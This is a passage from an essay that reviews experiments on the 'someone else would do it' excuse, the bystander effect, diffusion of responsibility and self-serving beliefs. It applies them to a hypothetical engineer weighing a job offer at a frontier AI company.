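Repetition has a large effect here partly because the researchers counted anyone who gave in even once in ten rounds as having given in. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price over the ten rounds instead, the share who gave in fell to about 57% both with and without a market, still above the one-round figures. Of the 98 people who decided ten times without a market, 57 changed their price at least once. They may have felt that a generous choice in one round entitled them to a selfish one in another, although Bartling and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation.

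This correction doesn't undermine the finding about the groups of eight, because everyone in the mouse experiment decided once. It is also weak evidence about replacement. When two people bargain over one donation, either can save it by refusing, so neither can say that someone else would have made the deal.

In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman set up markets in which people could say that someone else would trade if they didn't. Five buyers and five sellers traded, and every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trade in each round earned the two traders €3.80 between them, and the last ones 20 cents. In one market each person could trade once per round, and in a second three times, so anyone who held back reduced the number of trades the market could make. In a third market, any trader could make all fifteen trades, so holding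 back left the deal to somebody else.

People made 76% of the possible trades in the first market, 78% in the second and 99% in the third. When only 20 cents was left to share, 83% of people in the unlimited market still tried to trade, compared with 16% and 32% in the other two.

These last figures make the difference look larger than it is, because the rules kept many people in the limited markets from trying. In any round of the one-trade market, four buyers and four sellers had already used up their trade when the last trade came up, so at most two of the ten people could attempt it. Comparing what traders in the unlimited market did there with what they did alone is more informative. When they decided alone, only 9% would cancel a donation for 20 cents.

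A few people without scruples could have made most of the trades in the unlimited market, producing the same total without anyone relying on the excuse. To rule this out, Ziegler and colleagues formed groups of people who all cared moderately about the donations, and told them so. These groups still made 99.8% of the possible trades. In the original unlimited market, 72% of people with above-average scruples tried to make the least profitable trades.

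Ziegler and colleagues also changed how many others people expected to try to trade, before those people made their own choice. They showed some traders an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 people had tried to make the thirteenth trade, and others one in which nobody had. The first group then expected about 7.3 others to try, and the second about 3.6. Among those whose turn it was to make the first offers, 70% of the first group and 44% of the second tried to trade. The traders formed these beliefs before choosing, so they can't have made them up to excuse their choice.

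This is the best evidence that expecting others to act makes people readier to act themselves. It is weaker evidence that they reason about being replaceable, because a person who learns that eight others traded may just conclude that trading is normal. In related sessions, Ziegler and colleagues asked traders directly how likely it was that the next trade depended on them, and their answers were unrelated to how many others they expected to trade. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the question was too hard to answer while trading. That is plausible, but a person who can't work out whether the trade depends on her is probably not basing her decision on it.

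### Whether disapproval stops people

The people in the unlimited market didn't think what they were doing was fine. Ziegler and colleagues paid participants to guess how most others in their session would rate someone who took €1 and cancelled a donation. The average guess was close to "somewhat socially inappropriate", and people from the unlimited market were no more lenient than people from the other two. All three groups were slightly more lenient about cancelling a donation in a market than alone. One participant wrote afterwards, "my faith in humanity has taken a giant blow". Sykes and Matza's theory describes people like these, who break a norm they still accept.

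Bartling and Özdemir came to a more hopeful conclusion. In a 2017 working paper, they wrote that people don't use the replacement excuse if a social norm classifies the selfish action as immoral, but that without such a norm, people are more inclined to act selfishly when someone else would otherwise do so. In the published version, they say only that their data "are consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the effect of the excuse.

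The two sets of results may be compatible. "Somewhat inappropriate" is mild disapproval, and a stronger norm might have held. The traders also watched one another break the norm round after round, which could have made it seem less binding even though they still reported the norm. In either case, people can agree with a norm that is too weak to restrain them.

Danzer and Holzmann ran their survey experiment partly to explain this disagreement. In early 2025 they asked 2,414 Germans to choose between the plane and the train, between apples from New Zealand and Germany, and between ordinary and organic cotton T-shirts. The cheaper option always caused more emissions. For a randomly chosen fifth of the participants, the researchers carried out one of the choices. Participants who had picked the flight received the €25 they would have saved, while picking the train triggered a donation to reduce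 emissions by 156 kg of carbon dioxide.

One group read nothing extra, and a second read neutral information, for example that both the plane and the train would run. A third group also read that if they didn't take the flight, "someone else might take it instead". The fourth read that if they didn't take it, a seat might stay empty. In the preliminary results, both excuses led people to buy more of the cheaper, dirtier products. People who read them also expected others to be more selfish, thought selfishness more acceptable, and needed less money to choose the dirtier product.

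The fourth group's excuse, that the seat would otherwise go to waste, had the larger effect. It contradicts the other excuse, that somebody else would take the seat. If both make people more willing to fly, people may not be responding mainly to the facts about replacement, and any excuse may be enough. But both excuses also remind people that the plane will leave anyway, and that reminder could explain the effect in both groups.

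If excuses change what people think is acceptable, then norms can shift, and people who hear "someone else will" often enough may come to think less badly of the act. The engineer has no clear norm to rely on anyway, because people disagree about whether making AI training cheaper is wrong at all. Her situation is therefore closer to the one in which, according to Bartling and Özdemir's earlier paper, replaceability made people more selfish.

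### From ten euros to a job offer

The engineer can be fairly confident from these experiments that believing others will act makes people more willing to cause harm they disapprove of, even when they know the harm is real. The belief will probably affect her too. Someone who would never speed up the race if it depended on her alone could well do so once a recruiter mentions forty other applicants.

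It's unclear how much the belief would affect her. The gap was 13 points with the mice and 19 with the charity, and in the unlimited market 83% of people did something that 9% of them would have done alone. These figures depend on the rules of each experiment, and nobody has measured the effect on people who are choosing a career. Her decision involves $420,000 a year instead of €10, which makes an excuse more valuable to her. She also has weeks to decide instead of minutes. Her friends will know what she chose, whereas in Bonn even the experimenters who handed over the envelopes didn't know who had let a mouse die.

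The students could also make the claim more truthfully than the engineer probably can. Once one member of a group had taken the money, the mice would die, so a second member who took it did no further harm. The engineer could still add harm by sending the runner-up to a rival, so she can't apply the 0.2% from the mouse experiment to her case.

None of the experiments tested the claim that someone *worse* would do it. The other seven students would have killed the same mice, and the other traders would have cancelled the same donations. Falk and colleagues give a political example of the stronger claim. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, opposed a motion to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, arguing that other Western countries would supply the weapons with "nothing like the same compunctions". Falk and colleagues remark that such arguments may often be excuses, but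 their experiments can't show how often. The stronger claim would probably persuade more people, because it lets them think they are doing good as well as doing no harm.

The students couldn't talk to one another, either, whereas the engineer can ask other candidates to refuse too.

She should be careful what she infers from the people who have already accepted. At the end of their experiment, Ziegler and colleagues asked participants how much the typical person cared about the UNICEF donations. Participants from the markets with three or more trades per person underestimated how much others cared. They had seen people trade eagerly and taken this for indifference, although many of those people would have refused if the choice had been theirs alone. If two hundred engineers have joined a company, some may be as worried as she is, and each may wrongly assume that the others don't mind because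 they joined.

### How other people judge someone replaceable

People consider replaceability when judging others as well as when deciding what to do themselves. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, proposed that observers imagine the person gone, ask whether somebody else could have filled in, and hold her more responsible the more likely it is that the outcome would have changed. They call this the *counterfactual replacement model*.

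They tested it with a story about a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together. The village has four carpenters, four blacksmiths and two tailors, and any of them might be unavailable. Suppose each possible replacement is free half the time. Without the carpenter who helped, the village fails to build the ship only if all three other carpenters are busy, a 12.5% chance (0.5³). Without the tailor who helped, it fails if the one other tailor is busy, a 50% chance. The model therefore predicts that people will hold the tailor more responsible for the ship than the carpenter or the blacksmith, although each did one job and the ship needed all three.

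In three experiments, Wu and Gerstenberg varied the number of possible replacements, how likely each was to be available, and how likely the helper was to need replacing. The model predicted people's judgements well, and better than models based only on what actually happened. It also predicted judgements about physical objects in situations with the same structure, so it seems to describe how people think about causes in general.

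In these experiments the villagers always built the ship, so participants judged responsibility for a success. If people judge harm the same way, they will blame the engineer less when many others could have done her job. But Wu and Gerstenberg set out to explain causal responsibility, and they say moral responsibility also depends on a person's character and state of mind. An observer could agree that the engineer made little difference and still blame her for being willing to do the work.

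Andrew Fastow, chief financial officer of Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, served six years in prison for helping to hide its losses. In an interview that Falk and colleagues quote, he rejected the excuse that someone else would have done the same. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it", and compared it to excusing a murder because somebody else would have committed it.

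## Check who is left responsible

Fastow said Enron would have found another chief financial officer. That person would then have had to answer for the hidden losses, but Fastow did the work, so he answered for it. Similarly, if the engineer takes the job, she and her new colleagues will have to answer for the work, and the runner-up won't. Each person on the team may think that preventing the harm is someone else's responsibility. Psychologists have studied this kind of thinking since the 1960s, mostly in people who failed to help a stranger.

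### A seizure over the intercom

For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) invited New York University students to discuss the problems of college life. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom, supposedly to keep everyone anonymous. The other voices were all recordings. The experimenter said he wouldn't listen, and only one microphone worked at a time. The first recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked, said he was going to die and fell silent.

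The researchers varied how many other people each student thought were listening. They then timed how long she took to leave her room, which opened onto a corridor with an assistant at the end. Most of the students were women.

| Others who could hear the seizure | Students | Reported it before the victim's microphone cut out | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
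| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure. Of the thirteen who thought four others were listening, five (38%) never did. These are small groups.

The students who stayed in their rooms seemed worried. When the experimenter came in, many had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. Students in the larger groups said they knew others were listening but that this hadn't affected what they did. The table suggests it did, so the engineer can't rule out this influence just because she doesn't notice it.

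Darley and Latané were trying to explain why witnesses reportedly did nothing during the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The *New York Times* had wrongly reported that 38 people watched for half an hour and that nobody called the police, but the experiment doesn't depend on that story. Psychology Notes HQ's *The Bystander Effect*, citing a 2007 re-examination of the case, says that far fewer people clearly saw the attack, that many heard only brief sounds, and that at least one person called the police.

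### Three reasons to stay in the room

Diffusion of responsibility is only one reason people might hold back in a group. They might also take each other's inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong. Or they might suspect that something is wrong but be afraid of looking foolish.

These explanations apply at different points in the decision to help. According to EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, Latané and Darley later proposed that a person has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency and decide that she is responsible for doing something before she helps. Other people's calm interferes with seeing the event as an emergency, and diffusion of responsibility interferes with deciding that she is responsible. Embarrassment can stop her even after she has completed all three steps.

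Students could not tell over the intercom how anyone else was reacting, so they could not have hesitated because others seemed calm. Embarrassment is harder to rule out. Students worried about overreacting and spoiling the experiment, but those who thought they were the only listener had the same worries, and nearly all of them went for help quickly. So embarrassment may explain why students hesitated, but it doesn't easily explain why they hesitated more when they thought others were listening.

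Darley and Latané mention both feeling less responsible and believing that somebody had already gone for help, but their experiment couldn't separate the two. A student who believed another listener had already gone was making a prediction about other people, much as the engineer does, and could have been right, while a student who thought "this isn't up to me" wasn't predicting anything.

Suppose the engineer has joined the company and is in a meeting about releasing a model. She has noticed that the testers ran one of the safety tests on an older version, but none of the nine other people mentions it. She might stay quiet because she takes their silence to mean that it doesn't matter, or because she is afraid of asking a stupid question. She might assume that somebody raised it last week, which she can check by asking, or think that the head of testing should bring it up. Only in this last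 case has she left the responsibility to someone else, and finding out who is responsible won't do much about the other three.

### How well the finding has held up

*Bystander Effect*, an open textbook chapter by Barleben and O'Mahony, describes several studies that tested the idea in other settings, but no direct repeat of the seizure experiment. It also summarises a 1981 review in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with fewer than 53% in groups.

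*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation (an effect size of −0.35), which is much less than the drop from 85% to 31% would suggest. The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when an attacker was present and when the bystanders were not strangers. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster, and that other bystanders can provide physical support.

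Fischer had earlier run an experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. *The Psychologist* reported that when the man was small and skinny, 50% of people who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with another "participant". When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

The ordinary version of the effect has also appeared in a field experiment called *Be Responsible?*, in which a researcher dropped eight pens in front of each of 259 lone pedestrians. About 59% helped to pick them up when nobody else was there, and 42% when three accomplices stood by and did nothing. But the pedestrians could see the accomplices ignoring the pens, so some may simply have copied them.

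In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues later studied camera footage of 219 public conflicts in the city centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander did something to calm things down or help a victim. On average, about sixteen bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.1. The researchers counted even a calming gesture as intervention, but their footage had no sound, so they missed everyone who only shouted.

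That study didn't examine whether each person was less likely to act in a larger crowd, but *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention* (Liebst, Philpot and colleagues, 2019) did, using footage of 81 assaults in Copenhagen. Liebst and colleagues expected larger crowds to embolden people because the situations were dangerous, but each person was less likely to step in when more people were there. Somebody still intervened in 85% of the assaults. They point out that about three people are usually enough to stop a fight, so many of those who stood back may have seen that others had it under control.

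Recent researchers disagree about how to summarise this evidence. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites Fischer and colleagues for the view that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies. That is too strong, since their analysis found a weaker effect in such emergencies and the Copenhagen study found the usual bystander effect. The paper is more convincing when it says that researchers know little about how bystanders coordinate or why some interventions succeed. *Barriers to action* (2026), a review of emergencies, lists lack of knowledge, skills and confidence among the things that stop people from intervening, and these have little to do with the size of the crowd.

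### When more bystanders help the victim

Each bystander can be less likely to help while the victim is just as likely to get help, or more so. If each of n bystanders has a chance P of helping and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

Based on the figures from the seizure experiment, a victim would have an 85% chance of getting help before his microphone cut out if he had one listener, 86% (1 − 0.38²) with two, and 84% (1 − 0.69⁵) with five. Each of the five was much less likely to act than a lone listener, but the victim's overall chance of getting help by the end of the seizure would be almost the same. He would have waited longer, though. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds after the seizure began, he had about a 50% chance of having got help from a single listener and no chance with five.

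In another experiment, the victim clearly gained from having several possible helpers. Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues (*Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, 2017) gave seven students £10 each and let them share it with an eighth, who had nothing. In one version, the researchers picked one of the seven at random and carried out that student's choice. In the other, they picked only from those who had chosen to give, so the eighth student got nothing only if all seven refused. The share who chose to give was 44% in the first version and 33% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance, but the eighth student's chance of getting something rose from 44% to 94% (1 − 0.67⁷).

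Fromell and colleagues also looked for signs of diffused responsibility and found few. Students who kept their money expected fewer others to give than the givers expected, so they don't seem to have been relying on others to give. A separate group judged giving nothing to be about equally inappropriate in both versions. So when people do less in a group, diffused responsibility isn't always the reason.

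The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which colleagues often don't. Suppose four engineers know about the outdated safety test and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But suppose all four would report it if their manager seemed open to criticism, and none would otherwise. If he seems open 30% of the time, the chance is only 30%. A company can't assume that someone will report a problem just because many people know about it.

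### From bystanders to engineers

Before the engineer accepts the offer, a larger pool of candidates is worse for the people she is worried about, because one acceptance is enough to fill the post. If five candidates would each independently refuse with a probability of 80%, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The mice in Bonn likewise survived only if all eight students turned down the money. Once she has joined, reporting a problem is more like going for help for a victim, since one report can be enough if somebody acts on it.

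She would also be acting, whereas the students with the intercom did nothing. The man's seizure would have been just as bad if they had never come to the laboratory, but her work makes training cheaper. People generally judge harm more severely when someone causes it by acting than by failing to act. *Omission bias*, a preregistered replication with 313 participants, found that people judged harm through action more immoral and held the person more responsible for it, by roughly half a standard deviation in each case. So even if an observer would excuse a bystander in a crowd of forty, the engineer can't assume that he would excuse her because there were forty applicants.

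Still, people may also feel less responsible for harm they do together. *Social Agency as a continuum*, a review, links diffusion of responsibility to more aggression and risk-taking, as well as less helping. *Changes of Causal Attribution by a Co-actor in Situations of Obvious Causality* cites a study of violent crimes in which people who had acted in groups reported less guilt than those who had acted alone. The group offenders may, however, have been making excuses.

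Another difference is that colleagues know one another. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect among people who weren't strangers, but knowing her colleagues could also make an engineer at an AI company less willing to object to a release. In Copenhagen, the odds of intervening in a fight were about twenty times higher for bystanders who knew somebody in it, though the coders may sometimes have guessed that people were friends because they intervened. Barleben and O'Mahony describe a related experiment in which Manchester United supporters were more likely to help an injured jogger in a United shirt than one in a Liverpool shirt. The engineer would know the colleague whose release she might delay, while the people whom the release might harm would mostly be strangers.

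Colleagues also have assigned roles, which ought to make it clearer who should act but also give everyone else somebody to leave it to. The experiments provide little evidence about this. In one version of the seizure study, the other listener said he was preparing for medical school and sometimes worked in an emergency ward. All five students who heard this reported the seizure, about as quickly as those with an ordinary companion, so they did not leave it to him. But fetching help needed no medical skill, and five people are too few to show much. In Copenhagen, bystanders who were at work, such as bouncers, were not significantly more likely to intervene than anyone else. Neither case is much like an office where one person has the authority to stop a release.

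### Feeling less in control

A person who acts may feel less in control of the result just because somebody else could have acted instead. Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, had people watch a balloon inflate and press a button to stop it before it burst. Participants lost up to 30 points if they stopped it and at least 80 if it burst. In half of the rounds, a second player could also stop the balloon, and if the second player did so, the participant lost no points. The second player was really a computer program. After each round, participants rated from 1 to 8 how much control they had felt over the number of points they lost.

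Beyer and colleagues analysed only the rounds in which the participant stopped the balloon. In those rounds, pressing the button had the same effect whether or not there was a second player, and participants could see that they had stopped the balloon themselves. Even so, they rated their control about half a point lower when the other player could have stopped it. They also felt less in control when they lost more points.

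Half a point is a small difference, and the main analysis included only twenty people, who were losing pennies. But their situation is closer to the engineer's than the seizure is, because they did act, and the other person only might have. If the engineer starts to feel that her work isn't really hers because forty others could have done it, that feeling is no evidence that she has less control over what she does.

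Orders seem to have a similar effect. *Only giving orders?* asked people to estimate the time between their action and its result, and treats a longer estimate as a sign that a person feels less like the cause. Estimates were longer when people followed another participant's orders than when they chose freely, even though that participant had no official authority. They were also slightly longer when the action gave someone an electric shock. This is an indirect measure, and a person might misjudge a fraction of a second without feeling any less guilty.

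*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on people working with machines, reports that people feel less responsible for the outcomes of group decisions, particularly bad ones. It also cites evidence that a robot's presence can reduce people's sense of agency, much as another person's can.

Feeling less responsible doesn't always change what people intend to do. In *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, a Spanish study, 1,558 people read about a man's violence towards his partner. Those who imagined other witnesses rated the bystander's responsibility slightly lower (5.14 on average, compared with 5.45), but they were not significantly less likely to say they would call the police or help the woman. Saying you would help is easy in a survey, though, and most of the students in the seizure experiment would presumably have said the same.

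### Put a name to the harm

To find out whether anybody at the company has taken responsibility, the engineer can choose one possible harm and ask who would answer for it. The harm should be specific, because everyone at the company will say they are responsible for safety. For example, she could ask who would answer for it if cheaper training brought a release forward by two months, the testers ran only half of their planned tests, and criminals used the model to break into a hospital's network. That person has to know that preventing this harm is their job, be able to prevent it, and expect to explain themselves if it happens.

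Before asking anyone, she should write down one person's name. "The safety team" won't do, because its twelve members can each leave the job to the other eleven. An appeal to everybody may not achieve much either. In the experiment with the pens, the researcher sometimes wore a shirt with "Be Responsible" on the front, but the shirt did not significantly increase the number of people who helped.

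Then she should ask the person she named whether they agree. Suppose she named the head of testing. He tells her he only reports results and the release committee decides. A committee member says the committee relies on him to tell them if a model isn't ready. The chief executive says she never overrules the committee. All three may be describing the procedure accurately, but none of them expects to stop a release because half the tests are missing. The engineer should talk to them separately, since in a meeting the second person might agree with the first.

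If everyone names someone else, she shouldn't count on the company's tests when she estimates how much harm her work could do. She could also offer to take responsibility for them herself, with written authority to delay a release until they are complete. If the company refuses, she has learned how much influence her concern for safety is likely to have. If it agrees and she finds she doesn't want the responsibility, she should reconsider whether she is taking the job to make things safer.

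If the head of testing agrees that it would be up to him, she should ask what he could do about it. He may not know enough about hospital networks to tell which tests matter, or the chief executive may be able to release the model without his approval. Companies can also make a junior employee responsible for a risk without giving them any power over it, which mainly determines who gets blamed afterwards.

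His agreement would cover only the missing tests. The engineer should repeat the exercise for the harm that worries her most, which is that cheaper training speeds up the race. She would be making it cheaper, so she should write her own name first. If she would rather write "management" or "whoever they would have hired instead", she is doing what the head of testing and the committee did.

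## List what you gain from the answer

If the engineer writes "management" beside a harm she would help to cause, she no longer has to feel responsible for it. She gains more by believing that someone worse would take the job. If that is true, she can have an extra $420,000 a year and still think of herself as someone who makes AI safer, but if it is false, she has to give up one or the other.

This can affect her answer without her lying. In bargaining studies by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues, pairs of people played plaintiff and defendant after reading the same file about a Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from the driver who had hit him. Each person guessed what a real judge had awarded and could earn a small bonus for coming close. The plaintiffs' guesses were about $14,500 higher on average, although both sides had the same reason to be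 accurate. *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber, 2019) cites this research as evidence that people justify what benefits them by changing their view of what is fair.

People whose job is to be impartial have the same difficulty. Don Moore and colleagues asked participants to act as auditors for either the buyer or the seller of a company. The seller's auditors valued the company more highly than the buyer's did, even in private estimates, where being objective earned them more. The recruiter who tells the engineer how quickly the company fills its posts is in a similar position, and he may believe what he says.

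He could tell her that he gets a bonus if she signs, but that might not help. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and paid some of the advisers more if the guesses were high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose how they were paid than when they didn't. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not enough, and guessed worse than they would have without the disclosure. These were strangers giving advice about coins, and a recruiter who has to work with the engineer afterwards may be more careful. Still, the engineer shouldn't assume that telling her friends "I know I'm not neutral about this" has dealt with her own bias.

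### Choosing not to find out

A person can also protect a convenient belief by never checking it. In 2007, Dana, Weber and Kuang asked people to choose between $5 each for themselves and another participant, or $6 for themselves and $1 for the other participant. When people could see all the amounts, 27% took the $6.

In a second version, they at first saw only their own payment. Taking the $6 might leave the other person with $1 or with $5, and they could click a button to find out which, at no cost. Of the people for whom taking the $6 would leave the other person with $1, 63% took it.

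That comparison involved only 35 people. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues repeated it with 213 people in Pittsburgh in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (2022), with a children's hospital receiving the other payment. The figures were 17% and 55%, almost the same gap as before. This time each person made both choices, and many gave up a dollar for the hospital when they could see what it would lose but took the dollar when they would have had to click to find out. The researchers also drew 1,000 random samples the size of the original study from their data. The average p-value was 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so a study of that size could easily have missed the effect.

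The engineer could email the recruiter to ask whether the runner-up has another offer and what kind of company made it. That would take her five minutes. Until she asks, she can keep assuming that he would teach mathematics.

Even people who do look can use uncertainty as an excuse. Christine Exley found in 2015 that people valued a donation that might not reach a charity less when the alternative was money for themselves than when the alternative was a donation certain to arrive. The difference averaged about 10 percentage points, and it appeared even when the risk of failure was only 5%. When Ahumada and colleagues repeated the experiment, the difference was about half as large. If the engineer's refusal would almost certainly leave the post empty for several months, she might still use the small chance that the company would fill it at once as a reason not to refuse. Yet she would readily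 accept a much larger risk that her equity turns out to be worthless.

Ahumada and colleagues also found no sign that people who used one kind of excuse tended to use others, although people who were selfish without any excuse in one task were often selfish in another. So the engineer can't conclude from having sent the email that she is impartial about everything else.

### Thinking badly of other people

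For her claim to be true, somebody else has to be willing to do the work and careless about it. In *Conveniently Upset* (2015), Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues tested whether people think worse of others when it gives them an excuse. Two players in Argentina started with ten tokens each. One player, the seller, chose whether the experimenter would pay 1.50 pesos for each player's tokens, or 0.50 pesos per token plus 5 pesos to the seller alone. At the same time, the other player, the allocator, decided how many of the seller's tokens to take. An allocator who wanted to take a lot could tell herself that the seller had probably cheated her.

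The researchers let some allocators take up to two tokens and others up to eight. The sellers didn't know their allocator's limit, so it couldn't affect what they did. Yet the allocators who could take eight were much more likely to think their seller had taken the side payment.

Ging-Jehli and colleagues repeated the experiment in Zurich with 106 allocators, and Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a modified version in Cologne with 118 participants, about half of them allocators. The two middle columns give the share of allocators who thought their own seller had taken the side payment.

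| Experiment | Could take up to two tokens | Could take up to eight | Sellers who really took the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Tella and colleagues | 48% | 85% | 66% |
| Ging-Jehli and colleagues | 19% | 49% | 42% |
| Verrina | 86% | 57% | 80% |

The effect went the other way in Cologne, where Verrina had changed more of the design, for example by using neutral language, raising the side payment and telling allocators about their limit from the start. In Pittsburgh, Ahumada and colleagues found a gap of 22.5 percentage points in the original direction, just short of statistical significance. The same analysis of the original data gives a gap of 32.5 points. When they asked about sellers in general, the gap was only 3 points. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only Verrina's attempt in its entry on *Conveniently Upset* and records it as failed. That is too harsh, because it leaves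 out one replication that succeeded and one that partly did. Still, the effect is a poor basis for accusing anybody if it disappears or reverses when researchers change the wording and the payments.

The original effect may have come from a mistake about what sellers knew, rather than from motive. In the version that the Zurich and Pittsburgh teams repeated, a seller gained from the side payment only if he expected to lose about half of his tokens. An allocator who could take eight might have forgotten that the seller didn't know this limit, and assumed that the seller would take the payment to protect himself. Ahumada and colleagues told allocators that sellers didn't know, and suggest that this may be why they found a smaller effect.

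### Who was wrong

Even where the effect appeared, the people with more to gain from thinking badly of others judged them more accurately. Ging-Jehli and colleagues compared the allocators' guesses about all the sellers with what the sellers had done. In the original experiment, 66% of sellers took the side payment. Allocators who could take eight tokens guessed 64% on average. Those who could take only two guessed 48%, so they thought too well of the sellers.

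In Zurich, the researchers also asked 55 people who had no part in the game to guess. These neutral observers guessed 46%, the allocators who could take eight guessed 47%, and the allocators who could take two guessed 33%. The true figure was 42%.

Ging-Jehli and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Someone divides a sum of money, keeps a share x and leaves 1 − x to another person. Apart from what she gains by guessing accurately and the mental cost of fooling herself, her satisfaction is

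v(x) + D × v(1 − x)

Here v is how much a share is worth to whoever gets it, and D is how deserving she believes the other person to be. A higher D makes her happier, because she enjoys giving to someone she thinks deserves it, but the gain is smaller the more she keeps. If v is the size of the share, raising D by 0.1 adds 0.04 to her satisfaction when she leaves 40% of the money, and only 0.01 when she leaves 10%. So someone who can take very little has more reason to see the other person in a flattering light than someone who can take a lot. In this model nobody gains by thinking worse of the other person than he deserves.

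The researchers built the model after seeing the earlier results and tested it in Zurich, where the results supported it. They accept that other models could give different predictions. Theirs leaves out guilt, for example, and a person who feels guilty about taking money might well gain from thinking badly of the person she takes it from.

They had also run a game in which taking first was a form of self-defence. Two players had ten chips each. The first could take any even number of the second player's chips, and the second could then spend his remaining chips to take back two for each one he spent. Of the 80 first players, 62.5% took all ten. These players expected that the second player would have taken 8.2 chips from them if they had taken nothing. Those who took fewer expected to lose only 4.2.

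The players who took everything were more cynical than the rest. Their cynicism could be an excuse, but people who expect an attack also have a good reason to take everything. Having the chance to take didn't seem to make the first players as a group more cynical. On average, they expected the second players to take 6.7 chips, neutral observers expected 6.3, and the second players actually took 5.6. These differences could easily be due to chance.

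Something similar could happen at a frontier AI company. Among people who think the work is dangerous, those who believe that someone worse would replace them are more likely to accept an offer. A critic who interviews the staff will therefore hear this claim often, even if none of them adopted it because it was convenient.

### Guesses about third parties

Hajdu (2024), in *Excusing Beliefs about Third-party Success*, tested an excuse that depends on what an outsider does. The experiment took place in Prague and first appeared in a doctoral thesis, Hajdu (2019), *Essays in Behavioral Economics*. Participants decided how much money to take, up to 150 Czech crowns, before a third person tried to solve a matchstick puzzle. For some participants, the money came from a passive partner if the third person failed and from the experimenter if he succeeded. For others, this was reversed. The third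 person didn't know which arrangement applied, so it couldn't affect whether he solved the puzzle.

When his success would spare the partner, 97% of participants said he had solved it, compared with 83% when his success would hurt the partner. In a second run, Hajdu paid participants for guessing correctly, and the gap shrank from 13 points to 6, which could be due to chance. Only 62 people made the choice in that run, so it doesn't establish that payment narrowed the gap.

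Of the people who had not yet learned their role in the experiment, 96% said their third person had solved the puzzle, which made them about as optimistic as those who hoped he would succeed. So the gap seems to come from the participants who hoped he would fail. Their guesses were closer to the truth, because only 3 of the 17 people who tried the puzzle solved it. Everyone who guessed had seen the solution, which presumably made the puzzle look easy. The overestimate was several times larger than any effect of self-interest. The engineer could make the same mistake. If she finds it easy to make training cheaper, she may assume that the other candidates would too, and so overestimate how easily the company could replace her.

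People also claim beliefs that they wouldn't bet on. In *Conveniently pessimistic*, Samad (2024) gave 62 people online the equivalent of $12 and asked whether they would donate half. A random draw would set the probability, anywhere from 0 to 100%, that a donation would reach the charity, more than doubled. People who kept the money guessed 42% on average, but when they then chose between lotteries for themselves, one of which used the same probability, they acted as if it were 48%. For donors, the two figures were 55% and 52%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap among those who kept the money was significant on one statistical test and not quite on another. The guesses were also about a random number, so they don't show that people misjudge each other.

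Samad describes an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Sanchez that did concern other people. Participants who had acted selfishly said they expected their partners to be selfish too. But they kept their earnings from the game when they could have swapped them for a gamble that would have been better if they were right. If the engineer says her successor would be careless, a friend could ask how much she would bet on it.

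### How far to suspect the belief itself

A critic has little evidence for claiming that the engineer believes someone careless would replace her only because she wants the money. Most of these experiments were about a partner or a puzzle-solver, and none asked people how easily an employer could replace them. The closest evidence comes from the charity experiment with groups of eight, where outsiders' guesses gave no sign that group members, on average, exaggerated how little their choices mattered.

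The critic would have stronger evidence if he accused her of not asking about harm. A study six times the size of the original found that people avoided free information about harm nearly as much as in the original, while the evidence that people distort their guesses about others is mixed. So the engineer should worry more about what she has left out of the calculation than about whether her 90% should be 80%.

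She should also expect her interests to affect her judgment more where she knows less. In *Excuses and Redistribution*, Ahumada (2024) varied how uncertain participants were about whether effort or luck had determined their earnings. When they were more uncertain, they were more likely to attribute a partner's success to luck. The engineer can find out how many people applied for the job, but she knows almost nothing about how careful the runner-up is, so her wishes can more easily affect her estimate of the runner-up's care.

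### Gains on both sides

The engineer would gain more than a salary by accepting an offer from a frontier AI company, and she would also gain something by refusing it. She can write down each gain and what it might lead her to believe too easily.

| If she accepts, she gains | She may too readily believe that |
|---|---|
| $420,000 more a year | the company would fill the post anyway |
| Equity | this company is more careful than its rivals |
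| Status | hardly anyone else could do the job |
| Interesting work | cheaper training does little harm |
| The company of friends who work there | the staff would stop a dangerous release |
| Access to unreleased models and senior people | she would influence decisions |

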